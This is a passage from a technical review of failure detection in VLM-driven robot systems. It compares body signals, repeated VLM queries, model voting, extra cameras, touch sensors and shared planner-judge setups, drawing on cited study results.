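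Asking about the end state cannot establish who or what produced it. If somebody had already thrown a different can into the bin, the check could pass even though the robot had done nothing. Inner Monologue used a hindsight model to determine which action had taken place, so the two kinds of check could complement each other.

Choe and colleagues tested the trigger on 12 simulated tasks by replacing it with a VLM query every ten seconds. They scored each run by the share of the task's goal conditions met at the end.

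| Task | VLA alone | MPVI with a query every ten seconds | MPVI with the body signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up rubbish | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Bringing water | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Putting shoes on a rack | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Tidying a bedroom | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Without the trigger, MPVI's average fell by 47%, leaving it only slightly better than the VLA alone, and it did worse than the VLA on four of the tasks, including rubbish and shoes. False successes sent the robot to its next location too early, and false failures kept the motion planner from taking over from the VLA.

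In one example, a timed query returned success before the gripper had closed, because the head camera showed the rubbish bin the robot was supposed to grasp. The body signal came 120 frames later, when the right gripper had closed on something, and the system then sent the VLM the image from that wrist.

This example also shows why the ablation does not isolate the value of a second source. The two versions queried the VLM at different times and at different rates and, at least in this example, sent it different images. Fewer queries alone would reduce false successes, and LADDER's checks after a gripper signal also led to fewer premature moves than checks at intervals.

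Choe and colleagues do not report a and b for the checker, and they did not test the end-state wording separately. The trigger can also introduce errors, because if the body signal never comes, MPVI never queries the VLM, and the VLA continues a finished job until its time runs out.

### Several answers from one VLM

A designer without a second sensor can ask a VLM the same question in different words. Skreta, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *REPLAN*, using GPT-4 as the planner. When the robot could not complete an action, the system asked a VLM what was in the way, using two original prompts and four rewordings by ChatGPT. GPT-4 then replaced any object names that did not match the known scene and reduced the answers to one or two likely reasons.

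Skreta and colleagues tested this step in simulation with a bar that held a cabinet shut and a kettle that blocked a microwave door, repeating each test five times. The table shows the share of individual answers that gave the right reason, then the share of summaries that did. SAM is a tool that divides an image into separate objects.

| VLM | Cabinet: answers | Cabinet: summaries | Microwave: answers | Microwave: summaries |
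|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with SAM | 67% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| LLaVA | 23% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4V | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

The summary could recover the right reason from a minority of answers if the others were merely unhelpful. LLaVA, for example, often replied that it could not reason about the scene because the scene was simulated. Majority voting would have failed in such cases. When Qwen was the only model answering, it never gave the right reason for the blocked cabinet, so the summary could not recover it.

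The summary could also discard good evidence. In one microwave run, three of five answers correctly identified the kettle as the problem, one identified the cabinet door and one was inconclusive. A majority vote would have chosen the kettle, but GPT-4 chose the cabinet door, and the robot never moved the kettle.

In another run, the robot had to put a red cube on a crate that already held a yellow one. All the answers mentioned that the robot was holding the red cube, but none identified the yellow cube as the obstacle, so the summary identified the red cube in the gripper as the problem. The answers agreed because they all left out the same fact, although a limit on GPT-4V's output had also cut some of them short.

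Average task success fell by about 19 percentage points without the verifier, the component that corrected the object names. The verifier also checked the robot's plans and movement instructions, so this drop does not isolate the benefit of asking several questions.

#### Voting among models

Votes from different models should share fewer errors than repeated answers from one model. Taking the majority of three votes also avoids the main drawback of requiring every detector to agree. If each detector has a false-success rate of a = 0.2 and a false-failure rate of b = 0.1, and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers these rates to 10.4% and 2.8%. If all three detectors gave the same verdict half the time and independent verdicts otherwise, the rates would be 15.2% and 6.4%.

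The majority vote in FailBench suggests that real models often make the same errors. If three detectors were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time. FailBench's three strongest detectors each scored roughly 75% or somewhat lower, but their majority vote gained only about 2 points. An occluded gripper or a peg that looks seated can mislead several models at once, even if different companies trained them.

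### More cameras, touch and force

Another camera can help if it shows something the first one misses, as Pacaud and colleagues found with Guardian. The position of a single camera also matters. *ROVER* (2025) tested VLMs that estimate a robot's progress from video. The VLMs did best with the wrist camera and worse with fixed cameras to the left or right, probably because the object or gripper was sometimes hidden. The study tested each view separately, so it does not show what the VLMs would gain from having all three.

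Extra cameras have had mixed results for control policies. *TAVIS* (2026) retrained a policy without its two wrist cameras, and average success fell from 47.1% to 27.5% with a movable head camera and from 38.8% to 22.5% with a fixed one. In *RoboTacDex* (2026), none of three models improved significantly on two tasks when researchers added wrist or third-person cameras. The study suggests that extra views help only if the model can work out how they fit together. Both studies tested how well robots act, and an image that helps a policy aim the gripper may not help a detector judge the result.

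Touch and force sensors should share fewer errors with a camera, because poor lighting and blocked views do not affect them. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on five tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Input to GPT-6 Astra | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Camera images only | 14% |
| Touch only | 16% |
| Camera and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces described in text | 50% |

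Camera images and touch images were each of little use alone, but together they doubled the success rate. With camera images alone, the model repeatedly failed to grasp a bottle. Replacing the touch images with text raised the success rate again, so the benefit of a sensor depends on whether the model can interpret its output. These figures measure task success, so the gain could come from better control of the arm, better detection of errors, or both.

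Extra sensors do not always add information. Bedi also tried a detector with force data, but it did not differ measurably from the one with joint data alone. In *RoboTacDex*, touch sensing left success rates unchanged but changed how attempts failed. The robot tended to spin idly without touch sensing and to get stuck while adjusting its grip with it.

Touch can also confirm failures. The detector in *CoTacWAM* (2026) uses touch and proprioception and is independent of the policy that moves the robot. Once it confirms a failure, the policy uses that result and new sensor readings to correct the attempt. Requiring evidence of failure before a retry helps keep the robot from undoing finished work, but it does not help when the first source wrongly reports success and the system does not check the second.

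### One model as planner and judge

A VLM planner that receives the camera image could check a separate detector's output. This check is much weaker if the same VLM is also the detector, because it may misread the scene in the same way in both roles. For example, a model that mistakes a red mug for a can of Coke may send the arm to the mug and then confirm that the robot is holding the Coke.

In *A Pragmatist Robot*, Qu, Lan and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the same model, GPT-4o, to plan for a four-legged robot with an arm and to judge the results. After each action in their system, PragmaBot, the model compares images from before and after, describes what changed, and reports whether the action succeeded and whether the whole task is complete. The researchers present the shared model as an advantage because it brings the system closer to self-reflection.

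The judge was fairly accurate at recognising successful grasps. In 60 checks, Qu and colleagues reported 3 false successes (5%) and 4 false failures (6.7%). These percentages are shares of all 60 checks, whereas a is a share of the failed attempts and b is a share of the successful ones. If half the attempts failed, a would be 10% and b about 13%. If only 15 failed, a would be 20% and b about 9%.

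Most of the false successes occurred when the object was still on the table but appeared to be inside the gripper. A different VLM given the same image might well make the same mistake. The gripper's width, measured after the robot lifted its arm, would be a better second source.

Feedback from the shared model was still useful. On four difficult tasks with two attempts each, PragmaBot succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 35% for a system that used the current image but had no memory of failed actions. For example, when a container stopped the robot from grasping an apple, the model detected the failure and had the robot move the container. But Qu and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o with a separate judge, so the results do not show whether sharing the model helped or harmed performance.

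False reports of success can also do harm through PragmaBot's long-term memory. When the judge reports that a task is complete, the system summarises the run and stores it for use in similar tasks. A false report could therefore save a failed method as a successful one, and the robot might repeat it in a new scene even if the judge made no further mistakes.

Giving the planner and the judge separate prompts slightly reduces the overlap between their errors. PragmaBot's judge receives two images and a list of criteria, while its planner receives the current image and the history of actions. A designer can test how much the errors still overlap by collecting scenes that the planner has misread and measuring how often the judge misreads them too. If the judge misreads these scenes much more often than others, a separate model or another kind of sensor is likely to be worth the cost.

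### When the sources disagree

If two sources disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. The table gives the expected results of 100 attempts by a skill that works 80% of the time, using the earlier pair with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

| Reports | r = 0: step done | r = 0: step not done | r = 0.5: step done | r = 0.5: step not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report success | 64.8 | 0.8 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
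| They disagree | 14.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Both report failure | 0.8 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 14.4 |

By Bayes' rule, the step is done in 69% of disagreements, whether r is 0 or 0.5. If the robot treated every disagreement as a failure, most of the resulting retries would therefore be unnecessary. Looking again is safer when a retry could break something, but with independent errors the robot would have to do so in about 21 of every 100 attempts. If looking again always resolved the disagreement correctly, only about one false success and one false failure would remain per 100 attempts.

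Shared errors halve the disagreements but triple the false successes that both detectors accept. A low disagreement rate can therefore mean either that both detectors are good or that they make the same mistakes. Only comparing their outputs with the true outcomes can show which.

If the VLM in MPVI does not confirm the end state after a body signal, the VLA continues. When time runs out, the system marks the step as failed and goes on to the next stage.

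If one source is known to be better for a particular question, the planner can follow it. In Bedi's peg test, joint data were wrong in 36 of 150 episodes and vision in 4. Vision must therefore have been right in at least 90% of the episodes where the two disagreed, however their errors overlapped. For a grasp, the gripper's width is good evidence that the robot is holding something, but a camera is needed to identify the object. If the gripper registers an object and the camera shows a mug where the plan specifies a can, both reports may be correct. Reducing them to a single verdict of success or failure would hide the reason for the conflict.

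Huang and colleagues suggested telling the planner in text how uncertain each source is. This would preserve more information, but a planner may not use it well, and confidence scores did not help the models in *Tools Fail*. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any grasp that leaves the gripper fully closed, avoids that problem but needs exceptions. In one worked example for Inner Monologue, the robot asks a person whether it has picked up a Snickers bar, because the bar may be too thin for its gripper. A very thin object could leave the gripper almost closed, and the rule would then reject a successful grasp.
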